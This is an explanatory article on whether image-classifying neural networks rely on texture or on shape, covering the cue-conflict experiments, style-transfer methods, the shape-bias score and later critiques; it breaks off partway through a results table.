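# Texture bias and shape bias in convolutional networks and vision transformers

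## Texture, shape and the networks that classify images

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of the object in it. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and researchers disagree about which properties of an object these networks use. The dispute is mainly over texture, which is the pattern of a surface such as fur, and shape, which is the form made by an object's contours and parts.

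The best-known example comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They combined a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin to make a picture of the same cat with elephant skin in place of its fur. ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, gave the original photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. It gave the altered picture probabilities of 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for indri (a lemur) and 9.6% for black swan. The close-up of skin alone had produced the same three classes in the same order. People still see a cat in the altered picture, and across 1,280 such images they mostly answered by shape, while four networks mostly answered by texture.

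### How the networks work

Most of the networks in this debate were trained on the subset of ImageNet that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with one label per photograph. The organisers gathered the images through Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to check them. Many classes are narrower than everyday words, and 120 are dog breeds. Researchers measure accuracy on a separate set of 50,000 validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring.

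A network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each training image it computes a score for every class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A loss function then measures how far the probability of the correct class falls below one. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the procedure repeats over the whole training set many times. Nothing in the procedure specifies texture or shape, so the network can learn any regularity in the photographs that lowers the loss, including one that holds only in photographs of that kind. This is why accuracy often drops under a distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on, such as the large shift from photographs to sketches.

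A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image with small filters. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) describes one such network, VGG-19, whose filters each cover a window of 3 × 3 positions. At every place in the image, the network multiplies the values in the window by the filter's weights, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. The resulting grid of numbers, called a feature map, shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a pattern that moves in the image produces the same response at a new place in the map. After a few such layers, a pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the map's height and width. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional and 5 pooling layers, and each later layer takes the previous layer's feature maps as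 its input.

A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect that unit. Each extra layer widens it by a fixed amount, while pooling and other sub-sampling multiply it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) list a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 in *receptive field*, a code library that computes these sizes. That is more than twice the width of the 224-pixel images the network usually receives, so in theory its last layers can use information from a whole object.

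In practice the pixels in a receptive field do not count equally. A pixel near the centre reaches the unit by many paths through the layers, a pixel at the edge by very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out the simplest case, a stack of $n$ layers of $k \times k$ filters with equal weights. There the influence of a pixel falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian curve with standard deviation

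$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

Twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the influence of those pixels on the output is concentrated near the centre, with a standard deviation of less than 4 pixels. With eighty layers, the field widens to 161 pixels and the standard deviation only to about 7. Training and sub-sampling both enlarge this "effective" receptive field, so the figures do not apply directly to a trained ResNet-50. Even so, a large theoretical receptive field is weak evidence that a network uses long-range structure.

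A vision transformer (ViT) has no such gradual widening. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches, usually of 16 × 16 pixels, so that a 224-pixel image becomes a sequence of 196. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a learned position embedding, a second vector that marks where in the sequence the patch belongs. The layers then alternate between a small network that treats every patch separately and self-attention, which mixes information between patches. In self-attention each patch $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, all of length $d$, and its output is a weighted average of the values of all patches:

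$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Two patches at opposite corners can therefore interact in the very first layer. However, the model starts with few assumptions about images. Convolution has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, even which patches are neighbours. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, their models scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, they matched or beat the best convolutional networks, and the largest reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. Differences between published ViTs and published CNNs therefore often reflect training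 data as well as architecture.

### What counts as texture and what counts as shape

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that measurements taken in one part of the region are roughly the same in any other part. Fur and gravel are examples. The idea goes back to the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who conjectured that such statistics, in the form of joint histograms of pixel values, could identify a texture completely.

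A silhouette is the outer contour of an object in the image. Shape also includes contours inside that outline, such as the edge of a cat's foreleg against its chest. Local shape is the form of small parts and short stretches of contour, such as an ear or a wheel rim, while global shape is the overall arrangement of parts and contours. Cutting a photograph of a bicycle into pieces and shuffling them may preserve the shape of the wheel rims but destroy the bicycle's global shape.

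These definitions conflict when a picture repeats the same object many times. A single bottle has a shape, because its neck sits above its body and the image statistics at the top differ from those at the bottom. Many bottles side by side also meet the definition of a texture, because every sufficiently large window contains much the same mixture of necks, labels and glass. Geirhos and colleagues accepted this consequence and used such pictures as the textures of man-made objects, which often have no distinctive surface of their own. But these pictures still contain small, complete bottle shapes, and a network that labels one "bottle" may be responding to those shapes.

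The size of the supposed texture bias depends on how texture is defined. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define it more narrowly. They count only repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail as texture, treat colour as a separate cue, and object that the "texture" in the mixed images of 2018 also carries colour and local shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a broader definition that includes natural textures, small units that repeat across space and even surface noise. One of their test sets consists of Navon figures, named after the psychologist David Navon, in which a large letter is composed of small copies of another letter. The large letter serves as the shape and the small ones as the texture, so only size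 distinguishes shape from texture in these images.

### Style transfer

The elephant-skinned cat came from style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface appearance of another. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, introduced the version on which the later work builds. It uses a trained VGG-19 purely as a measuring instrument. Write $F^l_{ik}$ for the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$. The Gram matrix of the layer has the entries

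$$G^l_{ij}=\sum_k F^l_{ik}F^l_{jk}.$$

Each entry measures how strongly two filters respond at the same places. If one filter's responses at three positions are 1, 0, 2 and another's are 3, 0, 1, their entry is 1·3 + 0·0 + 2·1 = 5. Reordering both lists in the same way doesn't change this sum, so the entry keeps information about which features occur together but not about where they occur.

To combine a photograph with the style of a second image, the method starts from random noise and alters the pixels by gradient descent. It lowers two losses at once. The content loss compares the feature maps of the new image, position by position, with the maps $P^l$ of the photograph. The style loss compares the new image's Gram matrices with those of the style image, $A^l$:

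$$\mathcal L_{\text{content}}=\tfrac12\sum_{i,k}\left(F^l_{ik}-P^l_{ik}\right)^2,\qquad
\mathcal L_{\text{style}}=\sum_l \frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij}\right)^2.$$

Here $N_l$ is the number of filters in the layer, $M_l$ is the number of positions and $w_l$ is the layer's weight. The method minimises $\alpha\mathcal L_{\text{content}}+\beta\mathcal L_{\text{style}}$, where the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ sets the balance between preserving the content of one image and matching the style of the other. Gatys and colleagues took the content from one fairly deep layer and the style from five layers spread across the network.

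The separation is imperfect, and Gatys and colleagues acknowledged that usually no image exactly matches both the content of one image and the style of another. Some local shape also passes from the style image to the new one, which complicates equating "style" with texture. The Gram matrix ignores the position of a response, but each response already summarises a patch of image as large as the filter's receptive field. When Gatys and colleagues matched the Gram matrices of an ordinary photograph, the result preserved local arrangements but scrambled the global one, and the preserved pieces grew as they included deeper layers.

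The Gram matrix also doesn't capture everything people mean by texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 12 CNNs to compute Gram matrices for 5,640 pictures that human annotators had sorted into 47 kinds, such as striped or woven. They grouped the matrices by similarity and measured how much information the groups gave about the human categories. The best result was about 2.7 bits out of a possible 5.5. The grouping used no labels, so a classifier trained on the same matrices might extract more, but the match with human categories is clearly loose.

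The optimisation is also slow, because every new picture needs its own long descent from noise. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced it with a single pass through a network. Their method, AdaIN for short, takes the feature maps $x$ of the content image and $y$ of the style image and computes

$$x'_{ik}=m^{y}_i+\frac{s^{y}_i}{s^{x}_i}\,\bigl(x_{ik}-m^{x}_i\bigr),$$

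where $x_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in the content image and $x'_{ik}$ its new value. The mean and standard deviation of filter $i$'s map over all positions are $m^{x}_i$ and $s^{x}_i$ for the content image, $m^{y}_i$ and $s^{y}_i$ for the style image. The formula strips each content map of its own average and spread and gives it those of the style image. Huang and Belongie explain it with a feature that detects a certain brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average for that feature; after the swap the content image has the same high average, while the spatial pattern of its responses stays in place. A second network, the decoder, then converts the altered maps back into pixels. A setting $\alpha$, unrelated to the weight above, runs from 0 (the content image as it was) to 1 (full stylisation).

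AdaIN transfers less style information than the older method. The diagonal of the Gram matrix depends on the same means and standard deviations that AdaIN uses, but AdaIN has no counterpart to the off-diagonal entries, which relate different filters to each other. However, AdaIN is much faster. Huang and Belongie measured 0.027 seconds for a 256-pixel image, against 14.19 seconds for the older method. At those rates, processing the whole ImageNet training set would take about ten hours instead of seven months.

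Geirhos and colleagues made the conflicting images, including the cat, with the slow method. They then used AdaIN at $\alpha=1$ to render all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. In the resulting training set, Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), texture no longer predicts the class. Using different techniques for training and testing guards against a network that merely learns the quirks of one stylisation method.

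### Two hypotheses

Before these experiments, the usual account of CNNs was that early layers detect edges, later ones assemble the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last ones recognise a car from the combination. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and cite endorsements of it in two prominent 2015 reviews, one by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and one by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The evidence for it included visualisations by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, which often highlighted object parts in the higher layers. Jonas Kubilius and colleagues compared networks with people in a series of 2016 experiments and concluded that the networks learn human-like representations of shape. CNNs were also the best predictors of activity in the brain regions that people use to recognise objects, and people rely mainly on shape.

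The texture hypothesis holds that local textures matter more to a CNN than global shape does. Gatys and colleagues found evidence for it by training a linear classifier on only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer, which discards the positions of the features. The classifier reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, against 88.6% for the full network. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports that VGG-16, a similar network, reached 79.4% accuracy on texturised images, which lack the global arrangement of the originals, and 90.1% on the originals. It also shows that even a network limited to small patches does well on ImageNet.

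Neither body of evidence established whether ordinary networks rely on shape or texture. An object part in a visualisation is a local shape, and finding one does not establish that the network uses the arrangement of the parts. A classifier that succeeds with Gram matrices shows that such statistics are *sufficient* for ImageNet, but not that an ordinary network relies on them when shape is also available. These statistics also come from a deep layer, whose features may encode large pieces of an object.

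Sketches can help test whether a network relies on texture, since they keep an object's shape and drop its texture. Pedro Ballester and Ricardo Matsumura de Araújo reported in 2016 that two standard CNNs recognised sketches badly. However, sketches are a severe distribution shift for a network that has seen only photographs, so the failure could come from the unfamiliar medium as easily as from the missing texture. Geirhos and colleagues had the same problem with silhouettes and edge drawings. To get around it, they created the elephant-skinned cat, an image that looks reasonably like a photograph but combines the shape of one class with the texture of another.

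## Shape bias as the choice made when shape and texture conflict

Geirhos and colleagues first ran simpler tests in which shape and texture did not conflict. They collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories. The categories were animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). They made a greyscale copy, a black silhouette and an edge drawing of every photograph, using a standard edge-detection program for the drawings. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category.

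The study's four networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were all CNNs trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues mapped the networks' 1,000 classes to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". They replaced any colour photograph or texture image that a network misclassified, so the final set contained only those that all four networks got right.

On the greyscale copies, networks and people alike were right at least 97% of the time. The other tests separated them, as these accuracies show:

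| | Silhouettes | Edge drawings | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 40% | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 49% | 28% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 48% | 24% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 18% | 100% |
| People | 75% | 87% | 90% |

The networks' perfect scores on textures follow from how Geirhos and colleagues selected the images, but the scores on silhouettes and edge drawings fit the texture hypothesis. Without texture, the networks lost about half their accuracy or more, and ResNet-50 recognised fewer than one in five edge drawings of objects it had classified perfectly in photographs.

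However, silhouettes and edge drawings are also a distribution shift for networks trained on photographs, so low scores on them do not show which cue a network uses in a photograph. The comparison with people is unfair too, because people have seen drawings all their lives.

An image with conflicting cues is closer to a photograph, and the network's answer is easier to interpret. If a network classifies the elephant-skinned cat as an elephant, it has responded to the texture, and if it answers "cat", it has responded to the shape. Only an answer that matches neither, such as "truck", is uninformative.

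### The conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues took shapes from the 160 photographs and textures from the 48 texture images. The 7,680 possible combinations were too many for one person to judge in a single session, so they made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of these images the two categories were the same, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. They excluded those from the analysis, which left 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflicted.

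Geirhos and colleagues had selected textures that the networks could recognise when the texture filled the whole picture. If a network could not do this, its failure to respond to that texture on a cat would not be evidence of its preferences. The researchers did not select the textures in the same way for people, who had misnamed 10% of them.

In each trial, human participants saw a small square in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise mask for another 200. A grid of 16 icons then appeared for 1.5 seconds, and the participant clicked on one. The mask was meant to make the comparison with the four networks fairer by cutting short feedback in the brain, where later stages of vision send signals back to earlier ones. In the networks, signals travel only forwards. Geirhos and colleagues give the image exposure as 200 milliseconds in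 the main text of their November 2022 version. Another version gives 300 in the main text but 200 in the appendix, and the appendix's total of 2,200 milliseconds per trial is correct only if the exposure was 200.

The experimenters asked participants to click on the category they saw, guessing if unsure, and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Participants had practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each mistake, but received no such feedback on images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the texture of elephant skin.

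Ten people took this version of the test. Among their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The share was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks chose the texture more often than the shape. Geirhos and colleagues found similar preferences in a very deep network, a very wide one and a very compact one. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, also mostly chose texture, so the result was not specific to ImageNet.

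The percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture category. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues also made conflict images by filling the silhouettes with textures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and showed 160 of these images to 32 new participants. People again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with the style-transfer images. They put less weight on this experiment because they think filled silhouettes separate shape from texture less clearly than style transfer does. Even so, the result suggests that the size of a network's texture bias depends partly on how the experimenter combines the two cues.

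### Whether people could have answered by texture

The 95.9% figure could mean that people saw both cues and chose the shape, or that they often failed to recognise the texture. Two further groups of ten people saw the same images as the first group but with different instructions, and their results help to distinguish these explanations.

One group was told to ignore the texture and click on the shape. Its answers were almost identical to those of people given neutral instructions, which suggests that people use shape by default in this task. The other group was told to ignore the shape and click on the texture. It still favoured shape substantially, and its median response time was 942 milliseconds, compared with 828 under the neutral instructions. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape even when they try.

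Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the texture group's data and found that its members named the texture correctly in 14.2% of cases, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 categories. Yet people had recognised 90% of the texture images when a texture filled the whole picture. The textures were harder to name in the conflict images, perhaps because the shape interfered with people's judgement, as Geirhos and colleagues suggest, or because style transfer destroyed details that people need to recognise the material.

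*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that the textures are unclear to people. In the study, 88 people named either the shape or the texture in a sample of these images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

The short exposure may also have favoured shape. Hermann and colleagues note that in David Navon's experiments people processed a large letter faster than the small letters that formed it. If people also process a cat's outline faster than the elephant skin that fills it, showing the image for only a fifth of a second gives the outline an advantage. The human score of 95.9% therefore overstates how often people weighed two equally clear cues and preferred the shape, though this does not make people texture-biased.

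### Monkeys and the same images

In *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, Zaidi and Kar (2024) trained two rhesus macaques to choose which of two object categories a photograph showed, from a set of ten. They then tested the monkeys on images made by Geirhos and colleagues. When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys were right in 80% to 89% of trials, depending on the shape.

When shape and texture conflicted, the monkeys' accuracy varied greatly between pairings. For elephant shapes with chair texture, it fell to 14%. Guessing between two options would have given 50%, so something in these pictures, most plausibly the texture, drew the monkeys towards the wrong answer.

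Zaidi and Kar conclude that the monkeys' use of shape depends on context and is less robust than people's. They do not claim that monkeys have a general texture bias, which two animals and one extreme pairing are too little to establish. Species may not fully explain the difference, since the monkeys learned the task from photographs in the laboratory, much as the networks did, while the human participants already knew the categories from everyday life.

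Zaidi and Kar also recorded activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is critical for recognising objects. The pattern of activity there matched the monkeys' confusions between categories with a consistency of 0.36.

Recordings with a different set of images point more strongly towards texture. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* (2024) describes objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. Neurons in macaque IT cortex responded reliably to both shape and texture, but a decoder could read out texture more accurately. The experimenters then compared the neural response to one object with the responses to two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. The response to the object with the same texture was consistently more similar, and this texture bias was about as strong as in artificial networks.

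This comparison concerns patterns of neural activity, not a monkey's choices. The paper's explanation is that later stages of processing, perhaps beyond the IT cortex, produce the preference for shape in perception. The finding also weakens the older argument for the shape hypothesis, which was based on how well CNNs predict activity in these visual regions. If the region groups objects by texture, a close match with it is not evidence that CNNs recognise objects by shape.

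### The shape bias score

Later studies summarise the conflict test with a single number. Let $S$ be the shape match, the share of all conflict images that a model assigns to the shape category, and $T$ the texture match, the share that it assigns to the texture category. Then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{S}{S+T}.$$

A model is shape-biased if the result is above 50% and texture-biased if it is below. Geirhos and colleagues reported this percentage for people and networks.

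Hermann and colleagues reported all three quantities, which makes it possible to follow the arithmetic. To get an answer from a network, they added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes that belong to each of the 16 categories and took the category with the highest total. One of their ResNet-50s had a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4%, so its shape bias was

$$\frac{11.7}{11.7+48.4}=\frac{11.7}{60.1}\approx 19.5\%.$$

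The remaining 39.9% of the images, about 480 out of 1,200, count for neither cue. The network classified 11.7% of all the images by shape and 48.4% by texture. The score of 19.5% for shape, and the corresponding 80.5% for texture, are shares of only the images that count for one of the two cues.

The score also varies between networks of the same design. Hermann and colleagues obtained 19.5%, 21.9% and 23.2% for three versions of ResNet-50 that differed in training or implementation, all close to the 22.1% that Geirhos and colleagues reported. For AlexNet, however, they obtained 28.2%, while Geirhos and colleagues reported 42.9%. A difference of a few points between two published networks may therefore have little to do with architecture, and the safest comparisons are between networks that one group trained and tested in the same way.

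Even in such a comparison, a higher score does not have to come from better recognition of shape. Hermann and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training, in which a network learns from class labels, with rotation prediction. In rotation prediction the network sees photographs turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and learns to tell which rotation it has received, without any class labels. Hermann and colleagues then froze the convolutional layers of both networks and trained new classification layers on ImageNet, so that both could name objects. The results for ResNet-50 were:

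| First stage of training | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| Rotation prediction | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

The network trained on rotations had a shape bias more than ten points higher than the supervised network's, but its shape match was only 0.7 points higher. Most of the difference in shape bias comes from its lower texture match. Adding 0.7 points to the supervised network's shape match, with its texture match still at 48.2%, would raise its shape bias to 22.8%. Lowering its texture match to 29.8%, with its shape match still at 13.5%, would raise its shape bias to 31.2%. The network trained on rotations was also a much worse classifier, with 44.4% accuracy on ImageNet against 75.8%. It identified the shape in the conflict images about as often as the supervised network did, and more often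 gave an answer that matched neither cue.

The same change in training improved AlexNet's shape match more clearly, from 17.5% to 21.6%. Its texture match fell from 41.2% to 24.3%, which again accounts for most of the increase in shape bias, from 29.8% to 47.0%.

An untrained network that guesses at random among 16 categories will choose the shape's category about 6% of the time and the texture's category equally often, so its shape bias will be close to 50%, well above that of a trained ResNet-50. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations in Deep Neural Network Models* (2024) reports a shape bias of 46.6% for an AlexNet with random weights, although it identified the shape in only 5.75% of cases. Kim and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical models. One gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right, and the other gets 80% and 20% right, but both have the same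 shape bias.

The 2024 paper proposes a corrected score, the square root of the product of shape bias and shape match, which lowers the untrained AlexNet's score from 0.466 to 0.164. The correction is only partial because the new score still includes shape bias, so it still rises when texture match falls. The two ResNet-50s in the table have nearly the same shape match, but the supervised one scores 0.17 and the one trained on rotation prediction scores 0.21, a sizeable gap. Reporting shape match and texture match separately avoids the problem.

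The same paper found this pattern beyond rotation prediction. Across more than 100 trained models, increases in shape bias came at least as much from weaker responses to texture as from better recognition of shape. No model identified the shape in more than 52.5% of cases.

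## Whether the conflict test shows what a network relies on

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that people and networks have to classify the conflict images "based on the features (shape or texture) that they most rely on". They concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs tend to recognise objects by local texture instead of global shape, and they meant this to hold for ordinary photographs too. Extending the result to ordinary photographs requires several assumptions. The shape and texture cues must be separable, so that the answer "elephant" can only be a response to elephant texture. They must also be about equally strong, because almost any network would classify an image with a faint outline and a vivid texture by its texture. The cue that determines the answer on conflict images must be the one the network uses when shape and texture agree, as they do in nearly every photograph. The contrast with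 people also holds only if the experiment did not steer its participants towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) and Kim and colleagues have between them questioned all of these assumptions. Geirhos and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, although some control experiments in their original paper are relevant to the objections.

### The cues in the conflict images

Style transfer does not separate the cues cleanly, because it transfers some local shape along with the texture. Kim and colleagues tried to measure this leakage. They ranked categories by how well networks recognised them from each cue in the conflict images, then compared these rankings with those for silhouettes and edge drawings. The shape-cue ranking correlated with the ranking for edge drawings but not with the one for silhouettes, so the conflict images seem to test contour detail more than an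 object's overall outline. The texture-cue ranking also correlated with success on the shape-only images, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that shape had leaked into the texture. It could also mean that some categories are easier than others in any kind of image.

The cues also differ in strength. Style transfer covers the whole picture, so elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat. Burgert and colleagues point out that CNNs combine local evidence from all positions in an image, which favors a texture that is present everywhere. Networks show a weaker texture bias on filled silhouettes, where the texture stops at the object's outline, which suggests that some of the original effect came from the background. It is unclear how much, because filled silhouettes also lack the object's internal contours, which weakens the shape cue.

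The balance also varies from image to image. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard that is almost invisible under elephant texture and a bear that is invisible under clocks. When they asked people to name both cues in such images, people correctly named 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures. Networks showed the opposite imbalance. Across the ImageNet-trained CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, the top choice among all 1,000 classes matched the shape in 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%.

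Shape and texture cues are better described as "equally strong" when the viewer can recognise each one well on its own than when a network answers by each equally often. Adjusting the images until the answers were balanced would remove the difference researchers wanted to measure. Geirhos and colleagues partly checked that each cue was recognisable by choosing photographs and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly, but style transfer then altered both.

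### The answer screen

In the original experiment, people chose their answers from icons that were simple silhouettes of the objects. Burgert and colleagues argue that a person unsure which cue to follow would tend to match the outline in the picture to an outline on the screen. If they are right, the gap between people and networks is smaller than it looked, but the networks' preference for texture is unaffected.

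Geirhos and colleagues told a control group to answer by texture, but this group used the same icons, so its results do not isolate the icons' effect. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written category names in their own study, but they did not repeat the conflict test that way, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is unlikely to explain the whole human preference for shape, because Kim and colleagues' participants still found the texture much harder to name than the shape when asked about it directly.

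### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

Even perfect conflict images would not show whether a network relies on the winning cue in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues distinguish preference (which cue wins in a conflict) from reliance (how much accuracy on ordinary images depends on a cue). They argue that a cue may win because it is more conspicuous, not because the network needs it.

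A classifier can decide every conflict image by texture and still lose no accuracy when either texture or shape is removed from ordinary images. Suppose a classifier gives each class 3 points if its texture is present and 2 points if its shape is present, then picks the class with the most points. It labels the elephant-skinned cat an elephant, by 3 points to 2, and decides every other conflict by texture too, so its shape bias is 0%. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the class "cat" gets all 5 points. It still wins with 2 points if the fur is removed, and with 3 if the shape is removed.

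Sensitivity is how well a model recognises a class from one cue alone, and the made-up classifier here is perfectly sensitive to both shape and texture. Removing one cue would be the same as showing the other alone if images contained only these two, but real photographs also contain colour and background. An image of one cue alone also looks much less like a photograph than an image with one cue weakened. Researchers therefore measure sensitivity with images that isolate a cue and reliance with images that weaken one.

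The conflict test is still meaningful. It measures the relative weight a network gives to shape and texture when both are present and disagree, which matters wherever an object's texture doesn't match its class in practice. But showing that a network relies on the cue it prefers requires separate evidence.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues looked for that evidence through cue suppression, which weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph and leaves the others as intact as possible. They took 800 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each:

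- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter. It replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths fur or gravel but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

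Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of a given photograph. It appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and the participant chose a category name or a button marked "not clear". A network was counted as correct only if it assigned more than half of the total probability to the right category.

The table gives each accuracy on altered images as a percentage of the corresponding accuracy on the originals, which was 96.9% for people and 95.4% for the standard ResNet-50.

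| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
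| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

For the standard ResNet-50, Burgert and colleagues only cropped and flipped the training photographs at random. The modern recipe trains the same architecture for longer and alters the images much more heavily. ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are newer CNNs, and CLIP is a vision transformer trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture, and almost three-quarters when shuffling the small tiles disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. They do not regard this reliance as fixed by the architecture, because the modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape. Newer training methods do not always reduce the reliance,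 however, as EfficientNet kept only 24.0% of its accuracy.

The result for small tiles is difficult to explain if the network uses only fine texture. A texture's statistics are by definition much the same everywhere, so shuffling tiles larger than its repeating unit should change little. Consistent with this, the classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn, spider's web, stone wall and guacamole, which all have a distinctive pattern or surface. Shuffling impaired recognition of most other classes far more.

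Some of the figures depend on which images were tested. Most of the 800 photographs were those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and such images may contain enough redundant evidence to be classified correctly without one cue. When Burgert and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, an average of 62% of accuracy remained with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape disrupted. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, but the 38% loss from suppressing texture suggests that texture is also important.

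The networks' scores are also lower because an answer counts as correct only if it gets more than half of the probability. If the network's top choice counts instead, the standard ResNet-50 keeps 36% without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2 keeps 75%, within two points of the human figure. The order of the cues stays the same.

### What the alterations remove and what they add

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, objects that the results are hard to interpret because suppression leaves some of each cue behind, and adds that removing shape while keeping texture is harder than the reverse. Burgert and colleagues accept that suppression only reduces a cue, but their own checks show that it did not reduce the two cues equally. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, by their measures of fine detail, while shuffling small tiles left about 18% of the shape, by their measures of edges.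 A network that used both cues to the same degree could therefore lose much more accuracy from the shuffling than from the filter.

Shuffling also adds something new, because every tile ends in an artificial straight edge. To estimate the damage these edges do, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. The percentages of accuracy kept with an 8 × 8 grid were:

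| | Seams only | Tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

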